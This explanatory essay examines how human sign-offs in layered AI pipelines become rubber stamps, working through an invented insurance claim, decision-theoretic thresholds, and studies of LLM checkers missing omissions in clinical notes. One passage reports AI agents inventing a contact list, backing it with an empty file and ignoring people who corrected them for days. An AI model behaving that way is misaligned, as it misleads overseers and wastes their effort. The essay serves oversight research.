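# When human sign-off becomes a rubber stamp in layered AI pipelines

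## What a human sign-off is for and where it sits in an AI pipeline

A human sign-off is a person's approval that a process requires before an output or action takes effect. Sign-offs are much older than artificial intelligence. For example, a pharmacist checks a prescription before the medicine leaves the counter, and a manager countersigns a large payment. In a layered AI pipeline, a case now passes through a chain of automated stages (a filter, a recommender, a checker, a summariser) before any person sees it. The person at the end approves or rejects what the chain has produced. Companies and regulators often call this having a "human in the loop".

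Organisations want this last step for several reasons. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list the usual hopes: that people judge unusual cases better than software, that they bring in ethical and social norms, and that person and machine together decide better than either alone. They consider reducing risk the main purpose. A sign-off also gives the organisation someone who answers for the decision. It can change the decision's legal standing too, because the ICO's British draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated.

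A sign-off can name someone as responsible without reducing any risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in its briefing on human oversight that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Sign-offs range from an effective veto to a rubber stamp. A reviewer has an effective veto if he or she can in practice notice a bad case, reject it and have the rejection hold. A rubber stamp is a sign-off that the reviewer would give almost regardless of whether the case is good or bad.

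### One claim, from upload to approval

In an invented case, a hose behind Marta Lind's dishwasher splits and ruins her kitchen floor. Her home insurance covers sudden escapes of water and excludes slow leaks. She claims €4,200 and uploads a form, twelve photographs and a two-page plumber's report. Page one of the report describes the split hose and mentions old staining on the boards. Page two explains that the staining came from a different leak, which a plumber repaired years earlier. The insurer should therefore pay the claim.

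At intake, software reads the documents and fills in fields for the date, policy number, amount, cause and signs of long-term damage. It marks the last field "yes". The form has no field for the explanation on page two, so the explanation stays in the document archive and every later stage works without it. Intake organizes the file, but it also determines how the staining appears to later stages, without anyone having chosen that.

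Next, a filter decides which cases go to a person and which the system settles automatically. This one pays any claim below €500 that matches the policy and carries no warning. Lind's claim is too large and has a warning on it, so it goes on to a handler. The filter passes on her file without removing anything, but the handler never sees the claims it pays automatically and so can't object if one is paid wrongly. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a 2026 account of how the insurer uses AI, reports that fully automated processing covered 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and that cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. This kind of filter depends on the system being uncertain about the cases it would get wrong, because a mistake made with confidence goes through without human review.

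A recommendation model then compares Lind's fields with the policy wording. It recommends declining the claim under the slow-leak exclusion, with a confidence score of 91%. The handler is now asking whether anything is wrong with declining the claim, rather than what should happen to it.

The recommendation goes to an automated checker, a model that inspects another model's output for errors. When the checker is a large language model, the technical literature calls it an LLM judge. The checker correctly confirms that the exclusion exists, that the recommendation quotes it accurately and that the amounts agree. But it works from the same fields as the recommender, so it has no access to page two either. It marks the recommendation "passed". If it had found a fault, it would have sent the recommendation back for another attempt, so handlers see only recommendations that have passed a check.

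Finally, a summariser reduces the file to a few lines: water damage to kitchen floor, €4,200; plumber reports long-term staining; slow-leak exclusion applies; automated check passed; decline recommended. The summary leaves out the photographs and the confidence score. The handler sees these lines above two buttons. She or he presses "approve", and the system sends Lind a refusal.

Allianz runs a real pipeline of roughly this shape in Australia, for claims on food spoiled by power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes seven software agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent monitors data security, and four others verify the cover, confirm the weather event, look for fraud and calculate the payment. The seventh, an audit agent, reviews the process and summarizes all the agents' decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. This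 final review comes less than five minutes after the customer files the claim. The company presents the employee as the safeguard ("payout decisions are never automated"), and its 2026 account adds that experienced handlers take the potential rejections. Nothing in either account suggests that the system makes the mistake invented here. But the employee starts from a summary, and Allianz does not say how often anyone checks it against the customer's own documents.

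### Catch rate, false alarm rate, override rate

Judging whether a sign-off works requires counts from many cases. A case is bad if the output put before the reviewer is wrong, as Lind's refusal is, and good if the output is right. The catch rate is the share of bad cases put before a reviewer (or an automated checker) that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer rejects. The override rate is the share of all machine outputs that reviewers reject or change, rightly or wrongly.

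Suppose two handlers each review the same 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. The first rejects 30 of the wrong ones (a catch rate of 60%) and 19 of the right ones (a false alarm rate of 2%), for an override rate of 4.9%. The second has the same override rate but rejects 3 of the wrong ones (a catch rate of 6%) and 46 of the right ones (a false alarm rate of almost 5%). The second handler is a rubber stamp by definition, because they approve wrong and right recommendations at about the same rate, yet their 49 rejections are enough to look like active review in a monthly report.

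In general, if *b* is the share of bad cases in the queue, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

override rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

An organisation usually knows the left-hand side from its logs but none of the three quantities on the right. An override rate near zero is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial, and that the two should not be conflated. One way to distinguish them is to insert planted errors, which are known mistakes, into the review stream and measure how many the reviewers catch. Most measured catch rates come from such experiments.

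The catch rate also leaves out mistakes in cases that never reach a reviewer. If the filter had wrongly settled another 20 claims on its own, the first handler's catch rate would still be 60%, but the sign-off would have stopped only 30 of the insurer's 70 mistakes.

### Not looking, deferring, and having nothing to find

Lind's handler approved a wrong refusal. There are three quite different stories about how that could happen, and they call for different repairs.

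In one case, the handler hardly looks, even though the plumber's report is a click away, because similar recommendations have been right for months and the queue is long. This is automation complacency, which means checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for the tendency, gives three features on which definitions broadly agree: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. A handler who spends ten seconds on a €40 claim may be dividing the day sensibly, so a charge of complacency makes sense only if someone has said how much checking a case deserves.

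In another, the handler opens the report, reads page two, sees that the old leak has nothing to do with the claim, and approves the refusal anyway, assuming the system must have taken that into account. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a wider, classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as paying a fraudulent claim because no fraud warning appeared. A commission error is following a wrong machine instruction, as the handler does in approving Lind's refusal.

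In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both phenomena and concluded that they overlap, with attention central to each. An omission error in particular can look just like complacency to an observer. The distinction still matters in a pipeline because a lighter queue may help a handler who never opens the report, but is less likely to help one who already has time to read it and still defers.

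The remaining story involves no lapse. The handler reads every word on the screen twice, but the screen shows only the summary, with no link to the report. The summary lists long-term staining, a slow-leak exclusion and a passed check, so approving the refusal is the reasonable conclusion. The reason to object was lost at intake, four stages earlier, and the handler cannot recover it by reading more carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci's phrase "fictional human oversight" covers this situation, along with any other nominally supervised arrangement whose reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment.

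In all three stories, the insurer's log can show the same silent approval, meaning one with no written comment from the reviewer. Time stamps might show which handler never looked, but they would not distinguish the one who deferred from the one who had nothing to find.

### Oversight as monitoring and intervention

If a careful reader can still approve a wrong refusal, oversight has to involve more than careful reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight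 is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the handler's presence alone does not make it effective.

Monitoring, in their account, is a signal detection task, the psychologist's term for telling a faint signal from background noise. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must be able to detect it and must interpret it correctly. Lind's claim can fail at any of these points. Page two may be missing from the screen, it may be the fourteenth of fifteen attachments and go unnoticed, or the handler may read it and not see that it defeats the exclusion.

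Human intervention has two preconditions. The first, which Gaube and colleagues call oversight capability, includes authority, skill and the willingness to act. The second is feasibility, which means that an intervention has to exist, suit the situation and take an acceptable amount of time, effort and money.

They also grade effectiveness by how much it demands of the person. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they reject wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either one alone. Most sign-offs are supposed to provide error detection, which the catch rate measures. Synergy also depends on the false alarm rate, because a handler who overturns good decisions adds new mistakes.

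The framework divides this work into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the handler stops Lind's refusal. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. A claims analyst might notice that customers keep winning appeals over water damage, trace the pattern to the staining field and have the intake form rebuilt. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a compliance officer reads the complaints and orders the insurer to retrain the model. Only the real-time layer can help Lind before the letter goes out, but the faulty field looks like an ordinary fact on any single screen, so only someone who looks across cases is likely to find it. The layers are roles, so one person can work in several, and a handler who senses something wrong can pass it to the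 analyst.

This framework is conceptual, and so is the support for it. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models or agents interact, which would be a problem for any organisation that puts its only human reviewer at the end of such a chain.

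### What an effective veto needs

In Sterz and colleagues' more abstract account, a person who oversees a system effectively has causal power over it or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to act well (epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. For a sign-off in a pipeline, this means in practice that the handler needs evidence, time, competence, and authority, and that a rejection must take effect. If any of these five conditions is missing, the veto does not work. Even when all five are met, the handler can still defer instead of using it.

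Evidence means access to whatever could show that the output is wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or reasoning, confidence scores, and decisions that users can trace to their underlying grounds. Lind's case shows why the last item matters most. A plain summary of the reasoning for her refusal would have been clear and faithful to the fields, but it would not have helped. Kasneci and Kasneci ask for access to primary evidence, which in her case is page two.

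How much time a reviewer has depends partly on workload. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum quota for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. Sterz and colleagues would treat part of this as a matter of self-control, and would blame the job if it is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

Competence means knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail. Lind's handler needs to know that old staining does not prove a slow leak, and would benefit from knowing that the intake software records stains but not their causes. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

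The EDPS wants the authority to override written into the task description, and wants operators to be able to halt the entire system over a suspected systemic fault without fear of reprisal. But a handler whose manager questions every rejection and no approvals has that authority formally, not in practice. Authority here overlaps with what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because a reviewer whose pay depends on clearing the queue may stop wanting to find errors.

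The last condition is easy to overlook because the screen doesn't show whether it is met. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting that ignores the person's actions by default. An insurer could build one by accident. For example, Lind's handler presses "reject" and the case returns to the recommendation model, which runs again on the same fields. An hour later, the same refusal appears in a colleague's queue with a new "passed" beside it, and the colleague approves it.

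## How filtering and summarising can make approval the only reasonable answer

The colleague who approves Lind's refusal the second time is acting reasonably, because most recommendations in the queue are right, this one has passed a check, and the only worrying fact on the screen, the long-term staining, counts in favour of refusing. Decision theory shows that even a perfectly attentive reviewer should sometimes approve a bad case, and the earlier stages of the pipeline largely determine when.

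### A summary is a garbled copy of the file

A signal, in the statistical sense, is anything whose chances of turning up depend on the truth. Lind's file is a signal, because a plumber's page that explains away old staining turns up more often when a refusal is wrong than when it is right. The summary is a signal too, but the software makes it from the file and nothing else. Statisticians call a signal made in this way a garbling of the original. In symbols,

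Pr(summary | truth) = Σ Pr(summary | file) × Pr(file | truth),

where the sum runs over every file that could have come in. The first factor is the one to look at. A given file has the same chance of producing a given summary whether the refusal is right or wrong, because the summariser has no other access to the truth. A garbling need not misstate anything. If the software copied out three true sentences and dropped the rest, the result would still be one.

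The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that nobody does better on average with a garbled signal than with the original. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as three equivalent conditions: one signal is a garbling of the other; anyone with the original can carry out every strategy the garbled version allows; and every decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule likes the original at least as much, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose.

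A handler with the whole file could always run the summariser on it and act on the summary alone. They can therefore use every strategy available to a handler who has only the summary, and usually more.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the theorem's converse, that if one signal is not a garbling of another, it gives a better expected result for some decision and some prior belief. The theorem therefore does not rank a summary below the original file when the summary adds evidence. In Allianz's pipeline for spoiled food, for example, one agent confirms the weather event, so a summary that includes its finding contains information that the customer's file did not.

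Lind's pipeline adds no new information. The fields are a garbling of the file, and the summary is a garbling of the fields, so the summary is also a garbling of the file. According to *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), each garbling can lower expected utility or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. The automated checker may still be useful, because Blackwell's theorem assumes ideal reasoners and a real recommender sometimes reasons badly from good data. But a checker that works from the same fields can't recover what was on page two.

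The loss is sometimes zero. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes that a garbling the reader could undo, such as putting a file's pages in a new order, is as good as the original. More generally, a summary is as good as the file for any decision if it preserves everything in the file that bears on the truth. For one particular decision, it is enough that all the files that would produce the same summary call for the same action. "Claim €4,200, policy limit €3,000" may be all a handler needs to refuse payment above the limit, but it is useless for deciding what caused the damage. This is why Blackwell's theorem often can't rank two summaries of the same file. If one keeps only the amounts and the other only the cause, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the question.

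### How suspicious a reviewer has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a case is bad, given everything the reviewer has seen. *Cm* is the cost of a wrong approval, which for Lind means a ruined floor, no money and an appeal. *Cf* is the cost of a wrong rejection, where the insurer pays a claim it does not owe or spends an hour re-examining a sound refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *p* × *Cm*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Cf*. The reviewer should therefore reject when *p* × *Cm* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *Cf*, which rearranges to

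*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*).

Suppose a wrong approval does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Rejecting a recommendation is then reasonable only if the chance that it is bad is at least 20%. Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations in the queue are bad.

Suppose the summary given to Lind's handler in the original story had also included the line "customer reports burst hose", and that this line appears five times as often in wrong refusals as in right ones. Its likelihood ratio is then five, so it multiplies the odds that a case is bad by five, from 2 to 98 to 10 to 98, which makes *p* about 9%. A handler who weighs the line correctly still approves. Page two of the plumber's report is much stronger evidence. If pages like it are 30 times as common in wrong refusals as in right ones, the odds become 60 to 98, *p* is about 38%, and the same handler rejects. The handler needs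 evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 12 to reject, so a summariser that turns strong evidence into a mild hint can easily change the decision to approval.

Of 1,000 recommendations with the burst-hose line, about 93 are wrong refusals. Their summaries all look alike, so the handler approves all of them. If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong approval as a loss of 4, the total loss is 93 × 4 = 372. Suppose that opening the reports would sort the claims into 200 with a page like Lind's, where 76 refusals are wrong, and 800 without one, where 17 are. The handler would reject the 200 and approve the 800, losing 124 from sound refusals rejected and 68 from wrong ones approved. The total would be 192, roughly half as much. The average suspicion is 9% either way. The reports only spread it out, to 38% for some claims and 2% for the rest, and *Information and Learning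 in Economic Theory* includes such a spread around an unchanged average among its equivalent definitions of a more informative signal.

In that example, 124 of the handler's 200 rejections are mistakes, but the policy is still right at these costs. A manager who looked only at how often colleagues later reversed the rejections might conclude that the handler was too suspicious.

The result depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. If the manager queries every rejection, a wrong rejection may be as bad for the handler personally as a wrong approval. The threshold is then 50%, and the handler approves even after reading page two. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2022) studies a similar problem among researchers, whose readers may act differently on the same report because they hold different beliefs or want different things. A summary designed for the insurer's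 finance team may not serve the person who is supposed to protect the customer.

High stakes lower the threshold for rejection. Once a wrong approval is about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the burst-hose line alone is enough reason to reject. The handler would then reject all 1,000 claims that carry it, about 907 of them wrongly. A less wasteful remedy is to make a wrong rejection less harmful. If "reject" only means that someone opens the file, *Cf* is a few minutes of work, and a much weaker hint can justify rejecting.

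### What the earlier stages do to the starting odds

The 2% depends partly on the filter and the checker. If the insurer improved its checker to catch three quarters of the bad recommendations that now reach a person, the starting odds would fall to about 0.5 to 98. Page two, with the same likelihood ratio of 30, would then raise the odds to 15 to 98, or about 13%. That is below the threshold, so a handler who has the complete file open and understands it should still approve.

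The insurer now makes far fewer mistakes, but its safety case can't count the checker and the handler as two independent barriers, because the handler no longer stops errors like Lind's. To justify a rejection, the handler would need evidence almost 50 times as common in bad cases as in good ones. Improving the machine has made the sign-off redundant for this kind of error, even though the handler is as careful as before.

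The "passed" mark on the screen doesn't help handlers tell good recommendations from bad ones, because they see only recommendations that have passed. The 2% figure already takes the check into account, so a handler who thinks "only 2% are bad, and this one has even been checked" is counting the check twice.

A filter can also make the reviewer more useful. If it settles the simple, safe claims automatically and the bad cases are concentrated among the rest, the share of bad cases in the queue might rise from 2% to 5%. The weak burst-hose line would then bring *p* to about 21%, just enough to reject. The same line can therefore justify approval or rejection, depending on what the filter has removed. A handler who doesn't know the share of bad cases in the queue can't apply the rule properly, and few organisations know that share.

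### Counting what gets through

The override rule covers one case at a time, so this example uses invented numbers to follow the whole chain. An insurer produces 200 bad refusals in a year. Its filter forwards 170 of them to handlers and lets the other 30 go out automatically. The summary keeps the decisive fact in 60% of the forwarded cases, which is 102, and loses it in the other 68. Handlers catch 70% of the bad cases when they have the fact and 5% when they don't. On average, they stop 71.4 of the 102 and 3.4 of the 68, or about 75 of the original 200.

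With *B* for the number of bad cases, *g* for the share the filter forwards, *k* for the share of summaries that keep the fact, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ for the catch rates with and without it, the calculation is

cases stopped = *B* × *g* × (*k* × *c*₁ + (1 − *k*) × *c*₀).

| Pipeline | Bad cases with the fact on screen | Bad cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 102 | about 75 |
| Handlers catch 95% when they have the fact | 102 | about 100 |
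| Handlers catch every case in which they have the fact | 102 | about 105 |
| Summary keeps 90% of decisive facts, handlers unchanged | 153 | about 108 |
| Both the 95% handlers and the 90% summary | 153 | about 146 |

Ordinary handlers with the better summary stop more bad cases than perfect readers with the worse one. Improving either the summary or the handlers' reading by 30 percentage points stops about one more bad case per point. But training cannot get handlers with the worse summary past 105 bad cases stopped, because in 68 cases it gives them nothing to act on.

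Those 68 cases also show how careful reviewers, who do well on the other 102, can become a rubber stamp for part of the queue. If the handlers reject about 5% of good recommendations too, they treat good and bad cases alike when the decisive fact is missing, and so act as a rubber stamp.

The handlers catch 44% of the bad refusals they see, but the whole chain stops only 37% of them. Forwarding the 30 cases the filter missed would add about 13 catches at the handlers' 44% rate, or fewer if the filter and the handlers tend to miss the same cases. The 60% for the summary is the most uncertain number in the example, and only tests of real summarisers can provide a figure to replace it.

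### Conclusions travel further than the evidence

People had this problem long before software wrote their summaries. For example, a branch manager reads forty sales reports and tells headquarters that demand is softening. Headquarters plans accordingly without seeing the reports, six of which pointed the other way. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient has little means of checking it and can mostly only decide whether to trust the source. Influence therefore shifts towards the people who draw the inferences, even if they rank low in the organisation.

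In Lind's case, the uncertainty disappears in stages. Intake reduces the plumber's account of the staining to a "yes", the summariser drops the confidence score, which at least indicated some doubt, and the letter to Lind contains none. Whoever designed the intake form has never heard of Lind, but may well have the most influence over the decision.

People have the same weakness when they retell a claim they have heard, even if nobody is lying. They leave out how reliable the claim was far more often than they leave out the claim itself, largely because its reliability does not come to mind while they are talking.

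People do sometimes shade the truth. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) separates the two lines of thought. Simon mainly asked how an organisation should gather and pass on information when its members can only think through so much. March, especially in his work with Richard Cyert, was more interested in conflict. Departments slant their reports to influence the decision, and recipients learn to correct for the slant, which Cyert and March called "interpretive adjustment". A handler who has worked for years with an excitable colleague in the fraud team makes this adjustment without thinking. To do the same with intake software, the handler would have to know that it records stains and ignores explanations, and nothing on the screen shows this.

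Software agents can also absorb uncertainty from one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

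Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text to each other. Their example is a contractor who asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. In free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field for the departure airport makes the agent stop and ask. This works well when an answer is missing, but it would not have helped Lind, because every field on her form was filled in. The form had no field for the fact that mattered, and a stricter form would also have left it out. Linking each field to the page it came from would at least have let the handler return to that page.

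### When reading has a price

Giving reviewers the raw file may not help if they don't have time to take it in. The argument so far and Blackwell's theorem both seem to favour doing so, but the theorem assumes a reader who absorbs the whole signal without time or effort. Lind's file has only twelve photographs, a form and a two-page report, but a commercial claim may run to hundreds of pages, with the decisive sentence in an appendix, and the handler may have four minutes to review it.

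*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI in management decisions, explains why organisations want the software anyway. Managers' attention is scarce, so having a machine sort incoming cases and summarise long material can be worthwhile even when the machine is not very accurate. Economists have long made similar arguments. In the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, which Gibbons places close to Simon's approach, everyone in an organisation wants the same outcome, but acquiring, processing and communicating information all take resources, so it is rarely best to send everyone everything.

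The invented chain shows how this can favour the summary. Suppose the handlers instead received the complete files for all 170 forwarded cases. The files always contain the decisive fact, but if the handlers found it only half the time in four minutes, they would stop about 64 bad refusals, compared with 75 when they had the flawed summary. The summary keeps the decisive fact in 60% of cases, so if everything else stays the same, raw files are better only when the handlers find that fact in more than 60% of them.

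This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. A handler who skims the file for four minutes takes in only a garbling of it, and a rather random one. The summary is a different garbling. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the theorem does not rank them, and someone has to measure which one leads to better decisions at the speed people really work.

One compromise is to give reviewers a summary with a link to the full file. In principle, this leaves them no worse off than the summary alone, since they can ignore the link, but it helps only if they decide to click. Reid and colleagues suggest something similar for people who oversee groups of agents, whose activity can exceed what any human could read. They propose adding search, clustering and summaries to logs that stay open to inspection. In the example of the 1,000 burst-hose claims, where one unit is the cost of a wrong rejection, opening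 every report saved 180 units, or 0.18 per file. If a wrong rejection costs €100, a handler should spend up to €18 worth of time on each report, which is plenty to read two pages.

A claim without the warning line looks safer, so a handler with a long queue will reasonably leave its file unopened. *Behavioural feasible set* describes how decision support turns into "delegated judgement" once proposals routinely arrive in a form that suits a busy manager, with a plausible justification attached. The summariser then determines which files anyone reads, as well as what they see first. The summary in Lind's original case didn't mention a burst hose, so even with a link to the plumber's report beside it, the handler would have had no particular reason to open the report.

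## Tests of the machine stages: what summaries leave out and automated checkers miss

Lind's automated checker never saw page two of the plumber's report. Researchers have tried to fix this kind of problem, mostly with medical notes, by giving the checker the whole file and asking whether the summary leaves out anything important. This works much less well than one might expect.

Many clinics already run a short pipeline of this kind, which makes medicine a convenient place to look. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, a second model may check the draft, and a clinician signs it. The researchers tested only the machine stages, so their results show what the notes reaching a clinician would be like, but not whether the clinician would have noticed a fault or done anything about it.

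### What three scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The patients were either actors or fictional. A model checked every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share to 24.8%, and a scribe connected to a patient record might not have needed to invent those.

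Many of the errors look plausible in the note. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations, although the consultations were by telephone. In another case, the doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied.

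Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, and 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. Earlier audits by human reviewers put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors. The products account for some of that difference, but the standard of review also matters a great deal. The two refuting models had instructions to reject any finding they could defensibly reject. When Fox and colleagues told one of these models to review a fifth of the notes and keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

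The strict count is probably low, and neither figure is the true rate. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample, so the strict count contains few false positives. But both clinicians also thought that every rejected finding they saw, 13 in total, was a real error.

In the invented insurer's chain, the summary kept the decisive fact in 60% of bad cases. The census can't replace that number because it counts notes with any serious fault, whereas Lind's handler needed the particular fact that would have reversed the decision.

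### A note with a known hole in it

To test whether a checker notices omissions, researchers need notes that they know are missing something. They can't reliably identify omissions by comparing a scribe's note with a clinician's, because clinicians leave things out too. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

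The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without access to any note, and further model calls checked the list. The researchers used the list to fix the clinician's note, then deleted one specified fact and paired the two versions. They made 298 pairs this way, and another 202 in which the flawed version had a fact added or altered.

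Facts were hard to delete because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models. The researchers also made pairs in which they deliberately left in a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the checker gives the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half. The checker scores each note separately. Random guessing would get 0.5. The best simple checker scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied the two notes in 41%, so its result is 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

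The researchers tested eight simple checkers, varying whether the prompt asked about missing content as well as unsupported content, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether they asked once or eight times. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, even though they were given the complete transcript.

Even 0.63 overstates how well the checker would perform in a working clinic, which has only one version of each note. Two of the eight checkers flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The checkers that gave scores flagged fewer notes and caught almost no omissions.

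Rewording the prompt didn't fix this. One checker in commercial use was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered its catch rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. Explicitly telling it to report important omissions raised the rate to 25.6%, and all three versions flagged 12.1% of the complete notes. Asking a checker eight times and combining the answers added about 0.04 to paired discrimination. An automatic optimiser, which rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes it produces, generated prompts that looked better on the consultations used to select them but were no better on 47 new ones.

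These checkers ran with the model's reasoning switched off, to keep them as cheap as the ones companies use. Switching it on raised one plain prompt's score from 0.57 to 0.67. A checker built on a different company's model also did better, catching about 20% of flawed notes with 2% false alarms. A checker's performance on single notes therefore depends partly on the model and the budget. In both cases, though, added and altered content remained far easier to detect than omissions.

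### Nothing to point at

A checker can test a wrong dose by taking the sentence in the note and looking for support in the transcript. A missing allergy leaves no sentence to start from, so the checker has to go through the transcript, decide what belonged in the note, and search the note for each item. A prompt that asks "Is anything missing?" therefore calls for dozens of separate checks without listing any of them.

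In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had already found the problem in a much easier setting. They gave models a complete poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They did the same with number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrongly named ones. When they inserted lines from elsewhere instead of removing any, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

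They attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces. A deleted line leaves no text for attention to work on. Consistent with this explanation, scores rose by 35.7% on average when Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line had been deleted. But the marker also shows the model where to look, so the experiment doesn't settle whether attention is the cause. Markers wouldn't help a clinic, because anyone who could place one would already know where the omission was.

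The gap also appears in a different kind of task, though the models tested were no newer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models repair answer keys that contained two wrong entries or lacked two right ones. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, largely by adding entries freely. It proposed more than five additions on average to keys that were already complete.

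*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) points the other way. It tested checkers on replies from mental-health chatbots, where OpenAI's o3 caught every omission and a set of GPT models caught only 9.3% of invented content. But more than four in five of o3's omission flags were wrong, and a checker that flagged every reply would also have caught every omission. The result shows that a model can be made to flag omissions readily, which is easier than getting it to tell real omissions from false alarms. Physicians in one experiment with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes, so the weakness in detecting omissions may be specific to machines.

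### Checking one fact at a time

If checkers miss omissions because they have nothing to look for, the remedy is to write down what they should look for. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The first checker is a pipeline. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another drops the weak entries and grades the rest by clinical severity, and a further call checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second checker is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them in one answer. The optimiser had written this prompt earlier, and it had failed with reasoning switched off. It worked with reasoning switched on, flagging any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

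| Checker | Constructed notes: catch rate | Constructed notes: false alarms | Scribes' notes: catch rate | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists, then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a simple checker the list but asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. How the verdicts are combined also matters. A rule based on the share of facts present caught 7.6% of flawed notes, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the share. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and false alarm rate.

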